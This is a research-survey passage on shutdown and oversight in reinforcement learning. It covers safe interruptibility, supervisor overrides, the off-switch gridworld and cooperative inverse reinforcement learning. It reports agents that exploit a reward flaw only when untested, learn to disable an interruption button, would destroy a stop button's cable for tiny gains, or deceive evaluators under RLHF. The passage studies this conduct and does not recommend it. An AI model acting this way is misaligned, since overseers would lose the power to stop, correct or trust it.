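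A third experiment shows how a reward maximiser can use a supervisor's test. The agent chooses whether to perform a task in simulation or in reality, and in either case it can do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward.

| | Do the job properly | Exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation and, if the policy exploits the flaw there, makes the agent abort, for a reward of −3. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa ended up choosing reality, trying to exploit the flaw and getting caught. Ordinary Sarsa learned to expect the supervisor and chose the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw without being stopped. The evolution strategy learned to do the job properly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earned it the full reward of 3. Langlois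 and Everitt consider Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa arguably the best of the four despite their poor scores, because the supervisor can tell from their failures that the reward has a flaw.

### An agent for every computable environment

Q-learning and Sarsa need a small environment in which the agent can recover from any mistake. To find out whether safe interruptibility is still possible in much larger classes of environment, Orseau and Armstrong studied idealised agents that no computer could run. The best known is AIXI, which starts with a prior over all computable environments, updates it by Bayes's rule, and plans as well as possible given what it has learned. AIXI is unsuitable because it stops exploring too soon in some environments, and so is not even weakly asymptotically optimal.

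They instead use an agent that Lattimore and Hutter constructed for the class of all deterministic computable environments, those in which a computer program fixes the response to every sequence of actions. The agent searches a list of these environments for the first one consistent with everything it has seen, and follows the best policy for that environment. In case it has picked the wrong environment, it also explores in bursts of random actions. At time t it starts a burst with probability 1/t, and the burst lasts log t steps.

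Lattimore and Hutter prove that, with the usual discounting, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. They also prove that in this class no policy meets the strong standard for any computable discount function. In a world where "up" always earns 1/2 and "down" earns nothing, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because it earns less than the best policy during each one. If the world is changed so that, from that point on, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever, the agent never discovers the change. It continues to get 1/2, while the best policy is worth at least 3/4. No computable policy meets even the weak standard, because one can always build a computable world that gives a reward of 1 for whichever action the policy does not choose.

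The first of these impossibility results assumes a policy that fixes one action for each history, so an agent that explores at random can avoid it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter later constructed an agent that meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including probabilistic ones, provided it looks only a bounded distance ahead (*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, 2019). Orseau and Armstrong's theorem concerns the older agent and the weak standard.

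They make two changes to that agent. It keeps the same model between exploration bursts, which simplifies the proof, and it starts bursts with a probability that shrinks like 1/√t instead of 1/t. More frequent exploration lets κ_t, the bound on interruptions, rise faster. It can grow as 1 − 1/log(t + 1) instead of 1 − 1/log(log t), so after a million steps it can be about 0.93 instead of 0.62. By Theorem 18, the modified agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense in every deterministic computable environment.

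The first half of the proof shows that the agent spends nearly all its time following its model. After a million steps it will have started about 1,000 bursts of at most 14 steps each, which take up less than 1.4% of its time, and this share keeps shrinking. The second half shows that the model is good enough. The agent only moves down its list and can never move past the true environment, so it eventually settles on one model for good. Suppose that the best policy for this model fell short in the true environment by a fixed amount on average. Then there would repeatedly be some short sequence of actions that would show the model to be false. To carry it out, the agent must start a burst, go uninterrupted for the length of the sequence, and pick the right actions by chance. Each of these is unlikely, and the first two grow less likely over time, but slowly enough that the agent eventually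 succeeds with probability 1. It would then drop the model, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on it.

Orseau and Armstrong present the theorem as a counterexample to the concern, which they attribute to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. Their agent learns to act optimally in any deterministic computable world, except for a vanishing fraction of the time, but it will not try to stop an operator from repeatedly forcing it to follow a worse policy. This refutes the claim that any sufficiently capable agent *must* resist, since one exception is enough. The theorem is weaker evidence about what capable agents will tend to do. The agent accepts interruptions because it plans within models where it always carries out the actions it chooses, so it never accounts for the possibility of an override. An equally capable planner that did account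 for it would make the same calculation as the int-optimal agent, and would stay in s₁ in the two-state world.

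## What safe interruptibility does not guarantee

Orseau and Armstrong's theorems assume a correct reward function, unlimited time to learn, and interruptions that override the agent's actions. Real systems may not meet these conditions, and even when they do, the agent may still destroy its own off switch.

### When the reward is wrong

Operators most need a stop button when an agent does something its designers did not intend, which often means that the reward function has a flaw. A safely interruptible agent learns nothing about the flaw from the interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a simulated boat race in which the agent earns a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can earn just as much by moving back and forth over a single arrow. Jan Leike and colleagues, who built the test, trained two agents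 on it, and both learned to do this. If an operator took over and steered the boat around the track, a Q-learning agent would find that laps earn no more than moving back and forth, so it would have no reason to change once the operator let go. Here the theorem even guarantees something the operators don't want, which is that the agent will become as good as possible at collecting the reward it has.

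Orseau and Armstrong state this premise and propose narrower uses for interruption. Operators could take control of a robot before it does something irreversible, get it out of a delicate situation, or use it temporarily for a task it gets no reward for. An interruption also gives them time to correct the reward. An agent that treats interruptions as lost reward might learn to misbehave where nobody interrupts it, as ordinary Sarsa did in Langlois and Everitt's simulation test.

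Ignoring the supervisor led to a much lower score in that test. Q-learning began training with the intended policy because of the way it broke ties, and it scored close to 2 per episode, but by the end its score had fallen to about −3. Its failures revealed the flaw in the reward, but it would keep failing until somebody corrected that flaw.

### A guarantee about the limit

Safe interruptibility describes the behaviour an agent eventually converges to, with no limit on how long that takes, so at any given time the agent may still be avoiding its operators. To converge, Q-learning must also try every action in every state infinitely often, including the actions that operators want to prevent. Under the schedule based on visits, with c′ = 0.01, an agent that operators always try to interrupt in a certain state will escape interruption about twice in its first 10,000 visits. Two escapes may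 be too many if the state is dangerous, such as the edge of a cliff, and the expected number grows without limit as visits continue.

The schedules are slow because they allow for the worst case. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues, points out that operators will not normally try to interrupt at every step, so κ could rise faster in practice.

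The guarantee does not cover permanent shutdown, which breaks the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other and also ends learning. An agent might foresee its first shutdown and avoid it, even though a final shutdown can't bias an agent that will never act again. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objects that the method only changes what happens after an interruption, so it doesn't help with an AI that works out in advance that it must keep running to reach its goals.

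Yudkowsky's objection to safe interruptibility holds for a planner that accounts for overrides. He treats interruptibility as a property of systems that repeat whatever worked before. This overlooks the universal agent in the 2016 paper, but that agent plans without accounting for overrides, so it doesn't answer his objection.

### The off-switch gridworld

In a simulation, a shutdown can end one episode while learning continues in the next. Leike and colleagues used this to test interruptibility in 2017. Their agent crosses a small grid warehouse, receiving a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and losing 1 at every step. Its route leads through a narrow corridor where it might collide with workers. One cell of the corridor has a 50% chance of triggering an interruption, which holds the agent there until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can disable the interruption by first stepping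 on a button, but this lengthens its route.

Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour adds 4. An agent that ignores the button earns 50 − 8 = 42 in half its episodes and −100 in the rest, an average of −29. An agent that uses the button earns 38 every time, so the reward strongly favours disabling the interruption.

Leike and colleagues scored the agents with a hidden performance function that counts reward only in episodes without an interruption. An agent scores 42 if it ignores the button that disables interruptions and 38 if it presses it. The researchers call this measure an imperfect approximation of the 2016 definition. It can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming. An agent trained to maximise it could also acquire a new bias, much as deleting interrupted episodes can create one.

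The researchers trained two agents that use neural networks instead of tables. A2C learns on-policy, and Rainbow is an off-policy descendant of Q-learning. They trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to use the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts.

Rainbow's result depended on how Leike and colleagues set it up. The standard version adds up the rewards from several actual steps before relying on its own estimates, which would let forced actions influence the learning target. The researchers turned this feature off to avoid partly on-policy behaviour. They also had to change the program so that, during an interruption, Rainbow learned from the action it took (up) instead of the one its policy had proposed (left).

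### When the stop is an event in the world

The choice of recorded action matters because Q-learning ignores overrides but takes full account of how the world responds. If the recorded action is "up", the agent correctly learns that going up in that cell gets it nowhere. If the recorded action is "left", the agent learns that going left often fails there, which gives it a reason to use the button.

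Off-policy learning therefore gives no protection when the stop appears in the data as an event. In the earlier example, the task is worth 10 and there is a 0.3 chance that somebody presses the off button. If a press cuts the power and the agent's data show an episode that ended without a reward, Q-learning will estimate a value of 7 for leaving the button alone and 9 for disabling it, so the agent will disable it.

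Designers can often avoid this by recording the stop as an action, but only if the agent has an action with the same effect. The grid agent can stay in place by moving up, but a robot has no action equivalent to an operator picking it up and carrying it indoors. Leike and colleagues mention another proposal, by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, to continue the episode in simulation after an interruption. The agent can then learn from what would have happened, provided the simulation is accurate.

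### How different algorithms respond to overrides

Langlois and Everitt define a modified-action Markov decision process to study overrides in general. It adds to the ordinary model a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent performs action a in state s if its policy is π. The interruptible policy of the 2016 paper is a special case. The same function can also describe a filter that blocks certain actions, a faulty motor, or a supervisor who examines the agent's neural network before letting it proceed. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model as a causal graph in which the agent's decision affects the next state only through a separate variable, the decision after any override. The new graph shows explicitly that the agent observes the state when it decides but doesn't observe the override. The original diagram could mislead readers about this.

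An agent might evade overrides by changing its surroundings, such as by disabling a switch or hiding from a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to do this an adversarial state incentive. An agent might also shape its policy to avoid triggering the override, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. They cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions.

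An algorithm's incentives depend on the objective that its learning satisfies in the limit.

| Objective | Example | Incentive to change its surroundings | Incentive to shape its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | Evolution strategy | Yes | Yes |
| Value of the next state if the agent acts optimally | Q-learning | No | No |
| Value of the next state under the agent's own policy | Safe-Sarsa | No | No |
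| Value of the next state under the modified policy | Sarsa | Yes | No |

Q-learning's equation does not contain P_A, so it has the same solution whatever the supervisor does. Sarsa's equation accounts for overrides from the next step onward, but the agent chooses its current action as if that action will be carried out. The agent therefore learns to avoid places where a supervisor intervenes, but not to disguise its policy. An evolution strategy compares whole policies only by their total reward, so it can exploit any weakness in the supervision.

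Sarsa may also have no stable policy to learn, meaning no policy that is best by its own estimates. In one example, an agent can finish with a reward of 2, finish with −2, or collect 1 and choose again, with a discount factor of 0.9. The supervisor forces it to take the −2 only if its policy is to choose again with probability 1. At any lower probability, choosing again is worth more than 2, so the agent should do it more often. At probability 1, the supervisor will force it to take the −2 on the next step, so choosing again is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the agent should finish with 2 instead.

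The table leaves out policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and make actions more likely when high rewards follow. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether policy-search methods, which include these, could easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods with Sarsa as unsafe methods that a simple change can sometimes fix, but Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper proves this only for Sarsa. Safe-Sarsa replaces a single forced action in its learning target. A basic policy-gradient method has no single action to replace, because it learns from the total reward that follows an action, and an interruption can lower that total. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to disable the interruption.

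Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, in a task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The override favoured whichever actions the agent's policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action, but the override nearly always replaced it, and their reward averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy mostly chose the worst action, so the override usually gave it the best one, and its reward averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices about equally between the two better actions and averaged −0.54, although choosing at random would have averaged 0. Langlois and Everitt conclude that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other algorithms they analysed, and leave a precise account to future work.

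### Several learners at once

An agent that ignores its own interruptions may still learn from other agents' interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob never interrupts his own car, but it learns that following too closely keeps Adam from braking, and that the time saved outweighs the small penalty for following too closely. When there is snow on the road and Adam needs to slow down, his override still works, but he is afraid to use it because Bob's car is too close for him to brake safely.

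The 2016 definition doesn't carry over easily to this setting, because it compares an agent with the best possible policy, and the best policy for one car depends on what the other does. Learning algorithms for several agents often come with no guarantee of reaching an optimum. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility in terms of each learning step. For every initiation function and every interruption policy, it imposes two conditions:

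- There is a sequence κ_t tending to 1 under which the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
- Given the agents' current Q-tables, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update does not depend on κ.

This is a weaker standard because it doesn't guarantee that the agents will learn to act well. If there are several stable outcomes, interruptions can still push the agents towards one of them by making some updates more frequent than others.

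Whether agents meet the definition depends on what they can observe. Joint action learners see what every agent did and keep a value for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such agents meet the definition if they explore enough and use an update rule that does not depend on interruptions, such as Q-learning's. But storing these values becomes difficult with many agents, since ten agents with four actions each have 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, in every state.

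Independent learners keep values only for their own actions, which keeps the table small, but Q-learning no longer satisfies the definition. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if their choices match. An interruption makes the first agent choose 0 and the second choose 1. If the second agent already prefers 1, it chooses 0 only when it is not interrupted and picks 0 while exploring, which has probability (1 − κ) × ε/2. With an exploration rate ε of 0.1, the first agent's choice of 0 succeeds 5% of the time without interruptions and 0.5% of the time when the interruption probability κ is 0.9. The first agent can't tell that interruptions are the cause, so it learns a lower value for 0 than it would without them.

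Independent learners can satisfy the definition if every agent receives a signal whenever any of them is interrupted, and they all discard that step. Among steps with the same state and the same actions, discarding the interrupted ones doesn't favour any particular outcome, because the interruption occurs before the outcome and its probability depends only on the state. In the earlier single-agent example, deleting interrupted episodes failed because the operators interrupted after seeing a bad outcome, so deletion removed the bad outcomes. Discarding steps can waste a lot of data, however. If each of 100 agents is independently interrupted on 1% of steps, only about 37% of steps remain.

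Exploration also becomes harder with more agents, because the proof relies on steps at which all m agents escape interruption and explore together. The probability of this is a product of 2m small factors, so each factor can shrink no faster than one over the 2m-th root of n, the number of visits to a state. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the m-th root, but the product would then shrink like 1/n² and the argument would fail. Their alternative logarithmic schedule avoids this problem. With two agents and c′ = 1, each agent does not obey 90% of interruptions until its 10,000th visit to a state, whereas a single agent reaches that rate by its 100th.

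### Ignorance, indifference and the switch

In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter distinguish three ways to counter an agent's resistance to shutdown: indifference, ignorance, and uncertainty about the reward. They list Orseau and Armstrong's paper under indifference but use Q-learning as an example of ignorance. Q-learning estimates values as if the agent will always act optimally, so it ignores the possibility that somebody will change the agent's policy. They add that ignorance and indifference are equivalent in a certain sense, a result they attribute to Armstrong.

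Armstrong and O'Rourke call ignorance "effective disbelief", and the equivalence they prove requires that the agent cannot influence the event's probability. An agent that can reach its own off switch violates this condition. If it has accurate beliefs and receives a fixed reward for a press, it may disable the switch or provoke a press, depending on the size of the reward. An agent that acts as if a press were impossible has no such reason to do either.

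Ignorance also avoids one of indifference's failures. If a coin pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, Soares and colleagues' indifferent agent gains by building an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, because its formula leaves out cases where the button is pressed. A Q-learning agent whose button works by override would keep those cases in its data. The coin would still land tails half the time, so building the arm would be worth 5, the same as watching the coin.

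Neither approach gives the agent a reason to protect the stop button. Suppose one route to a goal gives a reward of 10, while another gives 10.1 but runs over the button's cable and destroys it. If there will be no interruptions, the cable has no value, so the best policy takes the second route. A safely interruptible agent must eventually learn to do the same, because otherwise it would keep getting 0.1 less reward than the best policy. Once it destroys the cable, the operators can't interrupt it, yet it still satisfies the definition of safe interruptibility.

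Designers could add a penalty of more than 0.1 for damaging the cable, but they can only do this for kinds of damage they have thought of. Operators could instead interrupt the agent whenever it approaches the cable, but it would never learn to stay away, and because κ is below 1, it would sometimes reach it. Yudkowsky raises the similar problem that a sufficiently advanced AI would have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible. An agent that doesn't take interruptions into account would have no particular reason to delete this code, but it would do so for a gain as small as the 0.1 in this example.

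An agent that acts as if no interruption will come also has no reason to prepare for one. Orseau and Armstrong describe an agent whose operators interrupt it for an hour every night at 2 a.m. or warn it before a stop. The operators would want the agent to minimize the harm from stopping, for example by first putting down anything it is carrying. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that such scheduled interruptions may require a completely different solution.

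## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Safe interruptibility assumes that the reward function is correct, so an agent learns nothing about what the operator wanted when the operator stops it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) instead assumes that designers often cannot write down the right reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot the fixed aim of maximising the human's reward, which it must infer from the human's behaviour. Later papers mostly call this setup an assistance game.

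### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximises a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function that observed behaviour maximises. Suppose a robot thinks someone is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea, and that people make the drink they prefer nine times in ten. After seeing the person make one cup of coffee, the robot should believe with probability 0.9 that they prefer coffee, and after two cups with probability about 0.988. Real cases are harder because many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so an IRL algorithm needs a prior or some other rule to choose among them.

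Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in a simple plan for a helpful robot: watch people, infer their reward function, and then maximise it. One is that a robot that adopts a coffee drinker's reward function will want coffee for itself. They fix this by making the robot want the human to get coffee, so that learning the human's tastes only makes it better at helping.

The other flaw is the assumption that the human acts optimally, as if unobserved. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher. A better teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and let it practice even if its first cups are bad. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL doesn't allow for these interactions because the robot only watches the human perform the task.

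### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the human a player. A CIRL game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and consists of the following elements:

- S is the set of world states. Both players see the current state s.
- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the current state and both actions.
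- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what this human wants. It stays fixed during the game, and only the human observes it.
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward for a step, which depends on the state, both actions and θ.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and reward parameter. Both players know it, so it serves as the robot's prior.
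- γ is the discount factor.

The game starts with s₀ and θ drawn from P₀. At each step, both players observe the state and choose their actions, then observe each other's actions and receive the same reward. The robot must not observe the size of the reward, because it could otherwise infer θ from the first few rewards.

The human and the robot share a reward, so both gain when the robot learns more about what the human wants. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither aim is part of the game's definition. Economists study a related problem in which an employer has to motivate an employee who has their own goals. In a CIRL game the robot has no competing goals, and all misalignment comes from its ignorance of θ.

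Alan Fern and colleagues had already studied assistants that don't know their user's goal, but they modelled the user as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the human as a second decision-maker, so they can ask how a human *should* behave towards a learning robot, and can therefore represent teaching.

### From two players to one planner

A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player, and an optimal pair maximizes the expected discounted reward. Finding an optimal pair looks very difficult, because when several agents hold different information, each may need to reason about everything the others might have seen. General methods for such problems take doubly exponential time.

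CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent makes decisions without seeing the full state. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every state it might be in, and updates it by Bayes's rule after each observation. It chooses actions partly for their reward and partly for the information they will reveal.

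The single agent here is an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule, which lists an action for every possible θ. In a kitchen, the rule might be to prepare bread if the human wants a sandwich and tomatoes if the human wants soup. The human takes the action listed for their θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from seeing that action.

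By Theorem 1, this POMDP has |S| · |Θ| hidden states, and every pair of policies in the game has a corresponding POMDP policy that earns the same reward. A kitchen with 18 possible states and four possible recipes gives 72 hidden states.

The coordinator and the robot see the same things, so they hold the same belief about θ. The future depends only on the current state, θ and the actions, so the past matters only through the current state and that belief. Some optimal pair of policies therefore uses only the current state and the belief, plus the human's own knowledge of θ (Corollary 1). The robot doesn't need to remember whether its belief came from one clear sign or ten weak ones.

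The remaining difficulty is the number of decision rules. If the human has three actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. If the robot also has three actions, the coordinator has 177,147 options at every step.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the game to apprenticeship, in which a human first demonstrates a task and the robot then works alone. The robot gets no more information about θ in the second phase, so it should maximise the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, weighted by their probabilities (Theorem 2).

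In the paper's example, the human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The human acts first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

A human who ignores the robot makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above. The robot knows this, so when it sees two staples it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. This is right for someone who cares little for paperclips, but a human with θ = 0.49 is nearly indifferent between the two products and would be better off with the 100 items the robot could have made instead.

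| Demonstration at θ = 0.49 | Human's output | Robot's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 | 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 0.49 + 0.51 = 1 | 50 × (0.49 + 0.51) = 50 | 51 |

By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better-informed choice.

Making one of each always yields 1 + 50 = 51 in total, while making two staples, followed by 90 more, yields 92(1 − θ). These are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By the same argument for paperclips, 51 = 92θ gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values the human should make one of each. The robot's replies remain correct, since its average estimate of θ after seeing one of each is 0.5, where 50 of each beats 90 of either. Neither player can gain by changing their policy alone, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

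This proves Theorem 3, that the best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations can be to demonstrate something else. Experienced users are therefore likely to break a designer's assumption that they simply do the task well. In this example, the gain is nearly 5 when θ is very close to 0.5, but over the whole prior the expected total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because most humans here have a clear preference that two items already convey.

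### Demonstrations in a simulated grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation to test how much teaching helps in a larger problem. A robot moves on a grid where several known points spread reward or penalty over nearby cells. The parameter θ gives the strength of each point, from −1 to 1. The human steers the robot for the first half of the time. The robot then uses a standard IRL algorithm to estimate θ from the path it has seen, and steers itself for the second half.

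"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares two simulated humans. The expert collects as much reward as possible while steering. The instructive demonstrator chooses a path that balances its own reward against matching the mix of places a robot that knew θ would be expected to visit. In a grid with two good areas, the instructive demonstrator visits both, while the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little from the expert except where the maximum is.

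The main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. The averages cover 500 randomly drawn values of θ.

| | Regret, 3 points | Regret, 10 points | Squared error in θ, 3 points | Squared error in θ, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 11.3 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Instructive | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 13.3 |

With three points, teaching removes nearly all the regret. With ten, teaching barely improves the robot's estimate of θ but cuts its regret by almost three quarters. A demonstration can therefore convey what matters for the robot's choices without conveying θ accurately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the advantage as especially large with ten points, but the absolute difference is only slightly larger than with three (11.8 against 11.1), and the proportional difference is smaller. No people took part, so the experiment measures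 what teaching would achieve if people taught this way.

### Teachers who make mistakes

The optimal policy pairs in the 2016 paper assume a perfectly rational human. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces this human with a noisily rational one, who errs at random but less often when more is at stake. The human chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected value for the team and β measures how rational the human is. Between two actions worth 1 and 0, the human picks the better one 73% of the time if β = 1 and over 99% of the time if β = 5.

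This makes the problem circular, because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on which actions the human considers valuable. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, where the interpretation and the choice probabilities agree, and calculate it backwards from the last step. They took the idea from research on how people teach each other. The human in their model is pedagogic, choosing actions partly for what they convey, and the robot is pragmatic, interpreting each action as the choice of someone who knows the robot is watching.

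One of their examples has a robot that wrongly believes the human wants salad. The human waits for a turn. A robot using IRL learns too little from this to change its mind, but a pragmatic one reasons that somebody who wanted salad would have added spinach, and starts to help with soup. With four possible recipes, the two approaches prepared the right meal with the following probabilities:

| Human's rationality | IRL | CIRL |
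|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The comparison changes both the human's behavior and the robot's, since the human in the IRL column does not try to teach. It therefore shows the advantage of having a teacher and a learner who understand each other. A new robot with an ordinary user may gain less.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) separates the two factors and removes the exponential growth in the number of decision rules. The human knows θ, so once a planner has fixed how the robot will respond to each human action, it can calculate which action a human with a given θ would choose instead of trying every rule. This reduces the planner's options at each step from |A^H|^|Θ| · |A^R| to |A^R|. The method still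 finds an optimal policy, and it also works for imperfect humans as long as their choice probabilities depend on the values of their actions.

In a cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard planning method took 395 seconds and the new method took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method used up 16 gigabytes of memory and failed. The new method solved problems with up to six recipes in under a third of a second, and an approximate version handled a kitchen with about 10¹⁰ states.

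In one of these games, soup needs meat, bread and two portions of tomato, while a sandwich needs meat and two portions of bread. A human who ignores the robot may start soup with any of the three ingredients, or a sandwich with meat or bread. If the human starts with bread, the robot can only put the chance of soup at 0.4. In the optimal CIRL solution, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Doing nothing is wasteful in itself, but it lets the robot infer exactly what to make.

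Malik and colleagues then paired each type of human with robots trained on different assumptions. When the human taught, the pair prepared the right recipe over 90% of the time, even if the human was noisy. When the human did not teach, success fell to about 70% with a rational human and 40% with a noisy one. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the human's behaviour, which designers do not control. A pilot study suggested that people do teach robots this way, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

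### Assistance compared with reward learning

Many systems learn a reward function first and then optimise it. Apprenticeship follows this pattern, and so does reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to fine-tune language models. In RLHF, people compare a language model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

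Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), argue that an assistance game does better than reward learning because one policy both learns about the reward and acts on it. Suppose the right meal is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking the human subtracts 1. A robot that thinks soup and sandwich equally likely expects 5 if it guesses and 9 if it asks, so it asks. If it is already 95% sure, guessing is worth 9.5, so it guesses. Nobody has to program a rule for when to ask. If the human is away, the robot can slice bread, which both meals need, and ask later, whereas a system that must finish learning before it acts would have to wait.

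Shah and colleagues also show that finding the robot's best response to a fixed human policy is an ordinary POMDP, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) recount in *AssistanceZero*. The human then becomes part of the environment again, as in Fern's model. This gives up the joint optimum but removes the need to assume that the human and robot have agreed on their policies.

The two approaches can use the same evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a single formal account of the many kinds of human behaviour from which a robot can learn a reward. These include demonstrations and comparisons, but also pushing the robot away or turning it off.

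Laidlaw and colleagues object to RLHF mainly because it rewards a model for winning evaluators' approval, which gives the model an incentive to deceive evaluators who can be fooled. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on θ itself, so misleading the human doesn't increase its reward. But training requires calculating that reward, which is easy in a game whose program stores the goal and much harder elsewhere.

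### Assistance in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with very few possible goals. The earlier work that Laidlaw and colleagues compare with their own had fewer than 20, while their game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A human who knows the complete plan, θ, builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, while an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

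Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, training the assistant with a simulated human that imitated recordings of real players. The assistant could build a house when it was given the plan, but without the plan it learned to do almost nothing. They suggest that the reward was too noisy, because it depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong.

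Rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant may gain by preventing the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself. The shared reward removes this incentive because a correct block is worth the same whoever places it.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, predicts the plan separately from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Such a search requires an estimate of each move's reward and of what happens next, and here both depend on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero's network therefore also predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next, and the search uses these predictions. The researchers tested the assistants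 on 1,000 houses not used in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated human placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best variant of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

An assistant trained with a poor model of people may fail with real ones, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models, using 18 recorded sessions with five players. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation and planning matched people's speed and predicted their actions almost as well as the imitation models, so they used it to train the final assistant.

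They then asked people to build the same house five times. After a practice round, participants built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an expert human, and with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, in random order. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. The study did not include RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues considered hard to apply to a task in which many single actions, such as a step to the left, mean little by themselves.

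The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, the human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others. The researchers had not programmed this response. The assistant treated the broken block as evidence about the plan and acted on its new estimate.

For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose having one model play a user with a hidden task and a second model judge whether the assistant has completed it. The judge would then stand in for θ, so the assistant could gain from the judge's mistakes.

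### Agreeing on what an action means

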